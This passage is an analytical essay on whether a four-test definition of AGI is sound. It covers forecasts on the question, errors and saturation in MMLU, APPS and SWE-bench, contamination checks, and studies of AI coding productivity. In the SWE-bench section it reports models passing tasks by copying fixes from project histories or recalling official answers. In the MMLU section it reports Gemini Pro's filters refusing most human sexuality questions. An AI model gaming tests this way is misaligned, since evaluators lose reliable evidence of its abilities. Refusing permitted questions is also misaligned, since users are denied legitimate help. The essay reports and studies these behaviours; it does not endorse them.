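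So passing all four tests would be good evidence that a system is general over tasks of up to a couple of hours. To conclude that it can also do work that lasts weeks, we have to assume it can combine short tasks into a longer project. That assumption is usually safe for a person but, as with other tests made for people, it may fail for a machine.

Some bettors share the doubt. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders bet on whether it will seem absurd to call the system that resolves question 5121 an AGI, and a copy of the page showed a 76% chance of yes. The market's creator worried about a rigid model that passes but cannot develop new abilities for itself, and proposed, as a rough guide, looking for fundamental limits that would stop the system from, for example, running a company or developing new medicines. The market had only seven traders and its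 creator decides the result, so the 76% shows little more than that some people have this worry.

### The case against requiring a robot

Other critics think the definition is too strict because of the car task. A system might do every job people do at a computer, from bookkeeping to chip design, but be unable to control a robot hand well enough to fit a small screw. It would transform the economy, but question 5121 would stay open. Morris and colleagues explicitly exclude physical tasks from their definition of AGI for this kind of reason. 80,000 Hours points out that robotics lags behind other areas of AI, so meeting Barnett's definition could be harder than building an AI that does remote work or helps with scientific research.

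There is some case for including the car even under a definition limited to intellectual tasks. Reading an assembly diagram and working out how a part must turn to fit are intellectual achievements, and Barnett lets the testers supply suitable hardware. But controlling fingers by touch is at best a borderline intellectual task, and even a brilliant system cannot give the demonstration if engineers have not yet built hands that are delicate enough.

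The same definition can be both too weak and too strict because the two complaints concern different abilities. The definition leaves out memory and persistence, which remote work needs, and includes dexterity, which it doesn't. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* responds to both complaints. Its organizers drop the robotics requirement and want something stronger than Barnett's criteria in every other respect.

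The combination also affects what the forecast means. Since one system must meet all the criteria, the question cannot resolve before the slowest of them is met:

T ≥ max(T_conversation, T_car, T_MMLU, T_APPS)

where each T is the date on which some system first meets that criterion. If the car comes last, then a forecast for question 5121 is mostly a forecast about robots, and the MMLU and coding targets hardly affect it. Someone who uses the date to guess when AI will automate office work could be wrong in either direction. The date may be too late because office work doesn't need a robot, or too early because none of the tests checks whether a system can work for a month. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

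### What the forecasts measure

According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast in 2020 was 50 years away. By 31 October 2022 it was 2040, according to Rose Hadshar's comparison of AI forecasts. The later figures come from copies of the page and reports by its readers.

| Date | Source | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | Hadshar | not given | 2040 | not given |
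| 4 February 2025 | Ånestrand | not given | about mid-2030 | December 2026 to March 2039 |
| 22 February 2025 | Metaculus | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| 9 August 2025 | Metaculus | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| February 2026 | 80,000 Hours | nearly 2,000 | 2033 | begins in 2029 |
| 15 March 2026 | Longterm Wiki | about 1,800 | September 2032 | not given |
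| 26 July 2026 | Metaculus's list of AGI questions | about 1,900 | October 2032 | not given |

The median moved 27 months later between February and August 2025. The passage of time could explain most of a similar delay for question 3479, but it explains much less of this one. In February 2025 the community put a 25% chance on the 20 months or so up to October 2026. If it had spread this evenly, about 7% would have expired by 9 August. The new median would then fall where the old forecast reached 53.5%, which is roughly May 2031. That accounts for at most half of the delay, and probably less, since few people can have expected a robot to build the car that spring. The rest must come from forecasters changing their minds or from the 242 people who had joined by August.

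Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date slipped by only three months. By the same arithmetic, the passage of time alone could have pushed it back by up to two years, so forecasters had apparently become more confident that the criteria were within reach. Both calculations are rough, like the one for question 3479.

All of this assumes that people forecast the criteria as written, but they may instead forecast whatever they think of as AGI and never consider the Ferrari. The figures from February 2025 give some reason to suspect this. A system must be able to build the car to meet all four criteria, so a 25% chance of resolution by October 2026 implied at least a 25% chance that an AI-controlled robot would be able to build it by then. Yet Ånestrand, writing the same month, named robotics as one of the two criteria that AI was furthest from meeting. The forecast is surprisingly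 high if people were thinking about assembling a car, and is easier to understand if many of them were thinking about the rapid progress of chatbots.

On the other hand, forecasters do not treat every question about AGI as the same one. In July 2026, their median for question 5121 was four years later than their median for question 3479. This gap could arise if they had read both sets of criteria, or if they had read only the titles, one of which contains the word "weakly". A better check would be to give the same people several definitions at once and see whether their answers differ.

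### The version in the 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came close to doing this. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 were experts. They worked in teams over four months, and the organizers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

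One of the tournament's questions closely resembles Barnett's. It concerns a unified system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across diverse fields and solve interview-level APPS problems. It replaces the model car task with Montezuma's Revenge, under the same 100-hour limit as in question 3479, so it requires no robot but still includes one test that takes more than a few hours.

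The XPT forecasts were later than the Metaculus forecast, even though the XPT question leaves out the robot and so ought to be easier. Hadshar gives a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts, when the Metaculus median for the harder question was 2040. Who was forecasting evidently mattered more than whether the question included the car or the video game. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, while the superforecasters lacked expertise in it and had already made some wrong predictions about computing power.

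Comparisons of forecasts can also easily miss differences in definitions. The summary table in 80,000 Hours lists both the XPT question and the forecasting group Samotsvety as using the same definition as Metaculus, but the XPT question leaves out the car. The January 2023 Samotsvety forecasts that Hadshar quotes require a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts, and their definition doesn't include an exam score, a coding score or a robot.

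Forecasts in the tournament varied widely with the definition of AGI. Participants also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their median for the four tests. The same method gives about 2056 for the experts, ten years after their median. This is only a rough sign that participants considered the four tests easier than AGI, because Bostrom might be slow to affirm that AGI exists or might not live to do so.

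A survey after the tournament used a third definition of AGI, as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that causes a comparably profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Yet the superforecasters who answered the four-test question had given even odds that a system would pass those tests by 2060, and the experts by 2046.

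The comparison is imperfect because the survey offered no reward for accuracy, and 78 superforecasters answered it, compared with 32 to 34 for the four-test question. These differences could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Many of these forecasters seem to have expected AI to pass a set of tests much like Barnett's decades before it could replace human workers.

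## The MMLU target and what passing it showed

Since December 2023, AI companies have claimed that their models meet one part of Barnett's definition, the 90% average on MMLU. Few people would say that the first of these models was an AGI, or that it could have done the bookkeeper's job. The test's history is therefore a good guide to how much weight to give a pass on this kind of threshold.

### How the test was built

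*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to replace language tests that models had mastered within about a year of their release. Many of the older tests covered common sense that almost every child has, whereas MMLU would cover subjects that people have to study.

Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and for graduate school admission. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has at least 100 test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every question four options because this format is easy to mark and researchers had no standard way to grade written answers.

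The subjects fall into four groups. The table paraphrases one question from each.

| Group | Subject | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Logical fallacies | Mill argues that each person's happiness is good for that person, so the general happiness is good for everyone taken together. Which fallacy is this? | Composition |
| Social sciences | High school macroeconomics | Which of these does US GDP leave out: American CDs sold in Japan, a French play touring US cities, an American singer's concert in Paris, or a US military base abroad? | The concert in Paris |
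| Science and mathematics | College biology | One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a recessive gene variant. What share of people carry the variant but will not get the cancer? | 38 in 400 |
| Other | Professional accounting | A worker owes $16,500 in tax. Her employer withheld $16,000, and she paid $300 when she asked for more time to file. How much is subject to the penalty for underpaying estimated tax? | $0 |

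The biology question takes a short calculation. If one person in 400 has two copies of the variant, then one gene copy in 20 is the variant, and the share of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. The other three questions mostly require knowing a definition or a rule.

Workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5%. Someone who knew 13% of the answers and guessed the rest would do as well. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but no expert sat the whole test. They took the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile of each underlying exam, such as 87% for medical licensing, and made "an educated guess" where they had no figure. The estimate therefore combines the scores of top candidates from many professions, and Barnett's 90% threshold requires one system to match their combined performance.

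The best version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. It did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could recite the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A person who knows college medicine can nearly always do primary school sums, so even the first results were a reason not to interpret a model's score the same way as a person's.

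### The first scores above 90%

Google reported the first average above 90% in *Gemini* (2023), where its model Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, up from the previous record of 86.4%. Google called this score the first human-expert performance on MMLU, though it exceeded the expert estimate by 0.24 percentage points and that estimate was partly guesswork.

The result also depended on how Google asked the questions. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% when it gave its most likely answer directly. To reach 90.04%, it worked through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough attempts agreed on an answer, the model gave that one, and otherwise it used its direct answer. Google used a separate set of questions to decide how much agreement was enough. Without the fallback to the direct answer, the 32 attempts scored only 85.0%, so most of the gain came from the rule for when to use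 them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 84.2% with direct answers, slightly ahead of Gemini Ultra, and 87.3% with Google's method. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*, Microsoft soon put GPT-4 back in front with Medprompt, a prompting strategy its researchers had first developed for medical questions. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that the exercise took just a couple of days. GPT-4's score ranged from about six points below the threshold to just above it, depending on the prompt.

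Good prompting is a legitimate way to bring out knowledge that a model already has. But a model may score below 90% only because nobody has yet found the right way to prompt it. Barnett counted only a model's first answer on the coding problems and set no comparable rule for the exam.

Recent MMLU scores for the largest models are hard to find because their developers have mostly stopped featuring the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that leading systems now match or exceed the human baseline. Smaller models score almost as well. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on samples of MMLU questions. Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered about 90% of 901 questions correctly (88 errors) in four broad areas, which were humanities, social science, formal subjects and science. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an earlier model in the same line, got 82%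 in those areas.

A developer gains little by reporting a score that its competitors' cheapest models can nearly match. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score near the maximum and their scores no longer differ reliably. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, soon became saturated too. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1% on it, and the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced it along with two other saturated tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

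### Errors in the answer key

Another reason to stop comparing high scores is that some questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 14 experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions per subject. They first checked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether the answer key listed that option. Where possible, they traced the question to its original source.

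"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Some are copying errors. In one chemistry question, for example, the second line of the question became option A, which pushed the last option off the list. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that does not appear. The answer key for a formal logic question marks one formula correct and another wrong, although the two are equivalent and differ only by a pair of brackets.

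The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. The last column of the table gives the highest score possible for a system that always chooses the true answer, assuming it is marked correct on every ambiguous question and makes no lucky guesses.

| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Official answer wrong | No correct option | Highest truthful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 4 | 63% |
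| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 4 | 93% |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 2 | 77% |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 0 | 98% |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | 2 | 96% |

A truthful system loses every question whose official answer is wrong or whose options are all wrong. In virology its score can be at most

100% − 33% − 4% = 63%,

which is well below the 75% that Barnett originally required in every subject. The experts checked only 100 of the 166 virology questions, and they agreed with one another less closely there than in chemistry, so the true ceiling may be several points higher or lower. It is very unlikely to be as high as 75%. In college chemistry, where they checked every question, a truthful system could reach 75% only by missing no more than two of the 77 questions open to it.

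These errors affect the 90% average much less. Across the whole test, about 1.4% of official answers are wrong and another 0.6% of questions have no correct option, so a truthful system could in principle average about 98%. The errors matter more for comparing good models, since faulty questions could account for the entire gap between scores of 93% and 96%.

Removing the faulty questions can change the rankings. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place on the full set to joint first on the sound questions. However, some of the comparisons in *Are We Done with MMLU?* cannot be right. The paper reports that GPT-4's score in human sexuality falls from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions are removed. Only 17 of the 100 questions were faulty, so a model that got 91 right must have answered at least 74 of the 83 sound ones correctly, or 89%. The two scores presumably came from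 different test runs.

A system can also miss the minimum score for a subject because it refuses to answer questions. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) found that Gemini Pro, with its safety filters on, responded to only 28% of the human sexuality questions, so it could not have scored above 28% on that subject even if every answer it gave was correct.

### Checking for memorized answers

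MMLU has been public since 2020, so a model's training data may include the answers. The most direct way to check is to search that data. Google did this for Gemini and removed the test material it found, but later found enough problems that it withheld some results, including those for LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word. Outsiders usually cannot repeat such a search.

Google also found that training on a little related text can raise a score considerably, even if the text doesn't include the scored questions. It trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages that matched the practice questions of HellaSwag, a common-sense test. The model then scored 96.0% on a separate set of HellaSwag questions, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4.

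Researchers can look for memorization without seeing the training data, because a language model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to text it has memorized. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the average probability GPT-3 assigned to each subject's questions with its accuracy in that subject. If memorization explained the scores, accuracy should have been highest in the subjects with the most predictable questions. The correlation was negative, at −0.43 when GPT-3 saw no example questions and −0.56 when it saw a few. This suggests that memorization does not explain GPT-3's scores, but it doesn't rule out memorization in models trained after the test came out.

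Errors in the answer key offer another way to check for memorization, since a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has probably seen it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that in professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the others, and suggests that the models had memorized them. This is weak evidence, because most of the faulty questions in those two subjects have more than one correct option, so a model could match the key without having seen it. Only two of the 18 faulty law questions and one of the 13 in formal logic have a wrong official answer.

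Virology is a better subject for checking whether models memorized the answer key, because so many of the key's answers are wrong. A model that gave only true answers could score at most 63% on the full set, while one that had memorized the key could score close to 100%. The leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the full set and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions, roughly as expected of models that know virology well and have not memorized the key.

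The most convincing way to test for memorization is to write new questions and see whether scores fall. In 2024, Microsoft researchers built MMLU-CF, a replacement for MMLU with new questions, reworded text, shuffled options and a private test set. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with about 88% on the original. But the new questions may be harder, so memorization may not account for the whole drop.

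Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, avoided most of this problem in the same year by writing more than a thousand new school mathematics problems matched in difficulty to GSM8K, an older public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Difficulty is easier to match in school mathematics than in university law, and the result may not carry over to MMLU. Still, it suggests that memorization inflates some models' scores but does not explain why the best models do well.

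*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also suggests that leaked answers are not the main cause of saturation. Across 60 benchmarks, a test's age and scale strongly predicted whether models had saturated it, but keeping the questions private made little difference.

### What a pass establishes

A genuine score of 90% is good evidence that a model can recall facts from many fields and combine them over a few steps. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* found that asking models to reason step by step sometimes lowered their MMLU scores, probably because most of the questions test knowledge. Reaching 90% was still a considerable achievement, and for several years the score was a useful sign of wider progress. In 2020 it was hard to raise by training for the test. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% in professional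 law. Further training on about 1.6 million legal case summaries raised this to only 36.1%. The large gains came later, from models that were also better at conversation and programming.

That supports using MMLU to compare the models of 2020 with those of 2023, but not treating any particular score as the arrival of AGI. Each question in the table of examples supplies all the facts needed to answer it and includes the answer among four options. An accountant with a real client has to find out which facts matter, notice which are missing, and write an answer without a list of options to choose from.

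MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong, which a bookkeeper needs to know to decide when to ask the owner for help. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* measured this separately as the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 91% of the science questions correctly but scored only 0.55 on this measure, which is not clearly better than chance. The faulty answer key may partly explain the low score, since a model looks overconfident when it is confident in a correct answer that the key marks wrong. But another small model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.87 on the applied subjects, so models can differ greatly in an ability that their MMLU averages don't show.

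Models also do worse than people on some tasks that written exams don't cover. Stanford HAI reports that the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. MMLU doesn't test this skill because its questions contain no pictures.

### Humanity's Last Exam

One response to a saturated exam is to write a harder one. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and directs the Center for AI Safety, did this with Humanity's Last Exam, which the center and Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. Many require a written answer rather than multiple choice, which makes guessing much less useful. Leading models initially got fewer than one in ten right. According to Stanford HAI, the best scores then rose by 30 percentage points in a year.

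The exam leaves the room for improvement that MMLU no longer does, so it can again separate strong models from weaker ones. To select hard questions, the organizers tried each submission on several leading models and rejected it if the models gave the official answer. This removes easy questions, but it also tends to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to have failed.

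Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that the models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, but all five faulty ones survive. Their share rises from 5% to

5 / (19 + 5) = 21%.

Expert reviewers catch some of these errors, but checking an answer is difficult when only a few people know the subject. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed the finding. If the true figure were close to that, a system that answered truthfully could not reach a 90% threshold in those subjects, just as it cannot reach the 75% floor in MMLU's virology section.

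Even with a perfect answer key, harder questions would mainly delay the point at which systems reach top scores. The questions still have short, known answers, and a system can answer each one without remembering the last. The new exam is a worse requirement for AGI than MMLU, because an ordinary capable adult would probably get almost everything wrong. Its creators wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert knowledge on closed questions but would not alone indicate AGI. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of researchers who study AI testing, warns that saturation does most harm on a benchmark with known validity problems, since people may conclude that the question of whether systems have the ability is settled. For MMLU, that would mean treating a 90% average as proof of general competence when it is mostly evidence of broad knowledge.

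## Coding accuracy targets and working software

The other numerical target in Barnett's definition is 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS. In one way this is a better target than a multiple-choice exam, because there are no options to guess from and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. People also use language models more for programming than for any other work, so researchers can compare the models' test scores with the results when companies use them.

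### How APPS marks a program

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) describes a benchmark of 10,000 coding problems from websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, where programmers set puzzles for one another. Half the problems are for training and half for testing, and they are sorted into three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Typical problem | Problems in the test set |
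|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Count the vowels in a word, which most people with a year or two of experience can do | 1,000 |
| Interview | A task from a technical job interview, perhaps involving trees or graphs (ways of linking items of data) | 3,000 |
| Competition | A task from an advanced school or university programming contest | 1,000 |

To reach the target, a system therefore has to solve 2,700 interview-level problems.

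One APPS problem is to write a complete program that counts how many unbroken substrings of a string of digits are even numbers. For 1234 the answer is six (2, 4, 12, 34, 234 and 1234). Testers run the program on inputs that the model hasn't seen, about 21 per problem on average. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 solved this problem by checking every substring. But a number is even when its last digit is even, so if the fourth digit is even, four even substrings end there. A faster program can therefore add up the positions of the even digits (2 + 4 = 6). For a string of 10,000 digits, GPT-2's method needs about 50 million checks and the faster one needs 10,000. The tests have time limits, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex, notes that models often found a correct method that was too slow to pass.

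Hendrycks and colleagues used two measures. The more lenient one is the average share of tests that a program passes. Strict accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test:

strict accuracy = (1/P) Σₚ Πc 1[program p passes test c]

where P is the number of problems. The product is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any of them. A program that passes 20 of 21 tests gets 95% on the lenient measure and nothing on the strict one. In 2021, the larger version of GPT-2 passed 9% of the interview-level tests but solved only 0.7% of the problems, which was the best strict score of the four models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried.

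Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Codex solved about 4% of the introductory problems with one attempt, nearly 10% with five and 25% with a thousand. If it had the same 4.14% chance on every problem and every attempt, five attempts would have solved

1 − (1 − 0.0414)⁵ = 19%.

The real figure was half that, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again. A best-of-five score counts a problem as solved if any of the five programs passes the hidden tests, so the tests are also used to pick out the right answer. Barnett allowed only one attempt, which is closer to the situation of a programmer who must deliver one version. But a developer who has a thorough set of tests can reasonably let a model try many times.

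### Whether any system has reached 90%

Published results near 90% are hard to find. The 2025 survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* lists APPS scores for about a dozen methods, and the highest at interview level is 55.0%. GPT-4 achieved this with CodeChain, a 2023 method in which the model revises its programs over several rounds, so whether the result counts as a first answer is debatable. With another method, in which it repairs its own code, GPT-4 scored about 70% across APPS, but the survey gives no separate interview-level score for that method.

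The 90% target therefore seems to have been presumed met rather than shown to be met. The presumption is reasonable, because models have become much better at programming since GPT-4 and developers have little reason to run an old test whose results no longer impress customers.

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that the hidden tests never reject a correct program, because so many people had already used them on the original websites. However, some contest problems have several right answers, and a simple comparison with one stored answer would mark the others wrong. If this happened in more than a tenth of the problems, no system could reach 90% just by writing correct programs. Audits of a newer coding benchmark show that this is a realistic worry.

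### SWE-bench and its faulty tasks

Developers largely replaced puzzles like these with SWE-bench, released in 2023, which tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a change to the code). Hidden tests then check that the patch fixes the problem and that everything else still works.

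In the original 2023 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI then paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500 that seemed fair, which it named SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on this set was 80.9% by February 2026. It also explains why OpenAI had stopped reporting its results on the test, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

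| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that the audit examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 in a review by AI agents and a researcher, 249 in a review by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | About 30% |
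| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The most common fault in SWE-bench Verified is a test that requires a detail the task never mentions. One task's tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails. Other tests check for repairs the task doesn't describe. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

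These faults put a ceiling on honest scores. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%,

so a score of 80.9% was already close to saturation. A 90% target would require 450 passes, at least 32 of them on faulty tasks. The most obvious way to pass those is to have seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks and found that all three could reproduce details of some official fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning recalled the release notes of a later version of the software. Above the ceiling, a higher score is better evidence of memory than of programming skill.

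OpenAI had some incentive to discredit a test that Anthropic's models had led for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and its second audit undermined its own recommendation.

The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of all of SWE-Bench Pro that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate of 30% is higher partly because it also counted tasks whose tests are too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. Without the tasks for which that was the main fault, OpenAI's two reviews come to about 23% and 25%. If roughly a quarter of the tasks are unsolvable, a score of 80.3% should be out of reach, so either the auditors were too strict or some models had help. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* supports the second explanation, reporting that Artificial Analysis had already dropped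 the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A coding test therefore needs an audit before anyone sets an accuracy target for it. On either of these tests, raising the threshold from 75% to 90% would favour a model that had memorized the answers over one that wrote correct programs.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

Even a sound test may accept a patch that nobody would want in their software. In most projects, a developer submits a change as a pull request (PR), and other developers review it before anyone merges it into the main version. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organization METR, compares this human review with the automated tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified.

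The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. As a check, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is acceptable, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

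After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Other patches did not fix the reported problem, or broke something elsewhere that the tests did not cover.

Higher test scores did not always bring more acceptable work. The share of patches that maintainers would merge barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them but failed on code quality instead. This is progress, but a team relying on the benchmark would have overestimated how much more usable code the newer model would produce. METR also found that acceptance rose more slowly than test scores overall, though it considers this evidence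 weak.

The study is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against the models. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a year old, so the 24-point gap probably doesn't describe current systems. However, the official fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, and larger changes give reviewers more to object to. METR's smaller earlier study, which used one model and METR's own staff as reviewers, covered 18 tasks that averaged more than 500 changed lines.

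### What a software job contains

The tasks in APPS and SWE-bench start after someone has decided what the program should do. Suppose the furniture company's bookkeeper complains to the maker of her accounting software that "the totals are wrong" in her March report. A developer has to find out which totals she means and whether they are wrong, since she may have misunderstood how the program treats tax. If there is a fault, someone must decide whether to fix it now or first finish a feature that other customers are waiting for. Some of those customers may rely on the current behaviour. A colleague then has to review the fix, and someone has to release the new version and watch for new complaints.

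SWE-bench tests one part of this sequence, the fix. A model given a task can assume that the fault is real, worth fixing and possible to fix in a single change.

OpenAI traces many faulty tasks to the original reports, which people wrote for colleagues, often during a long exchange of messages. Careful auditors remove vague requests because they make bad test questions, but such requests are normal at work, and good developers deal with them by asking for clarification. Removing more of the ambiguity therefore makes the marking fairer but the tasks less like a developer's job.

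AI systems may still be able to do the rest of the job, but an accuracy score provides little evidence of whether they can. To find out, we have to look at what happens when developers use them.

### What happened when developers used the tools

In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Later tools have done much better.

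*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Before the announcement, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

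Not all of this is necessarily due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of colleagues whose use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is a rise of 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

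Although the company had made pull requests a target, developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose along with the total. The main downside was in review. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewing AI-written code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

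The company did not undo changes more often than before, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues could not measure failures in production or how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on AI spending. The gain in its older code was small and uncertain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of the process in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

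| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards something a customer can use. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of newly launched apps did not. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

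Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by bottlenecks. Code is useful only in combination with human work such as review, and their estimates imply that code is a poor substitute for that work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights shows what this means. If C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort, output is

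Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

When C and H both equal 1, Y is also 1. If AI raises C to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y only to 1.26. The same limit would apply to a model that solved every APPS problem instantly, as long as people still had to do everything else. The limit would change if AI took over part of H, as automated review had begun to do at the company that He and colleagues studied. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which may follow a different pattern.

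### The port of Bun

A project from May 2026 shows that a recent model can do much more than solve short, separate problems. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript software. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at a cost of around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

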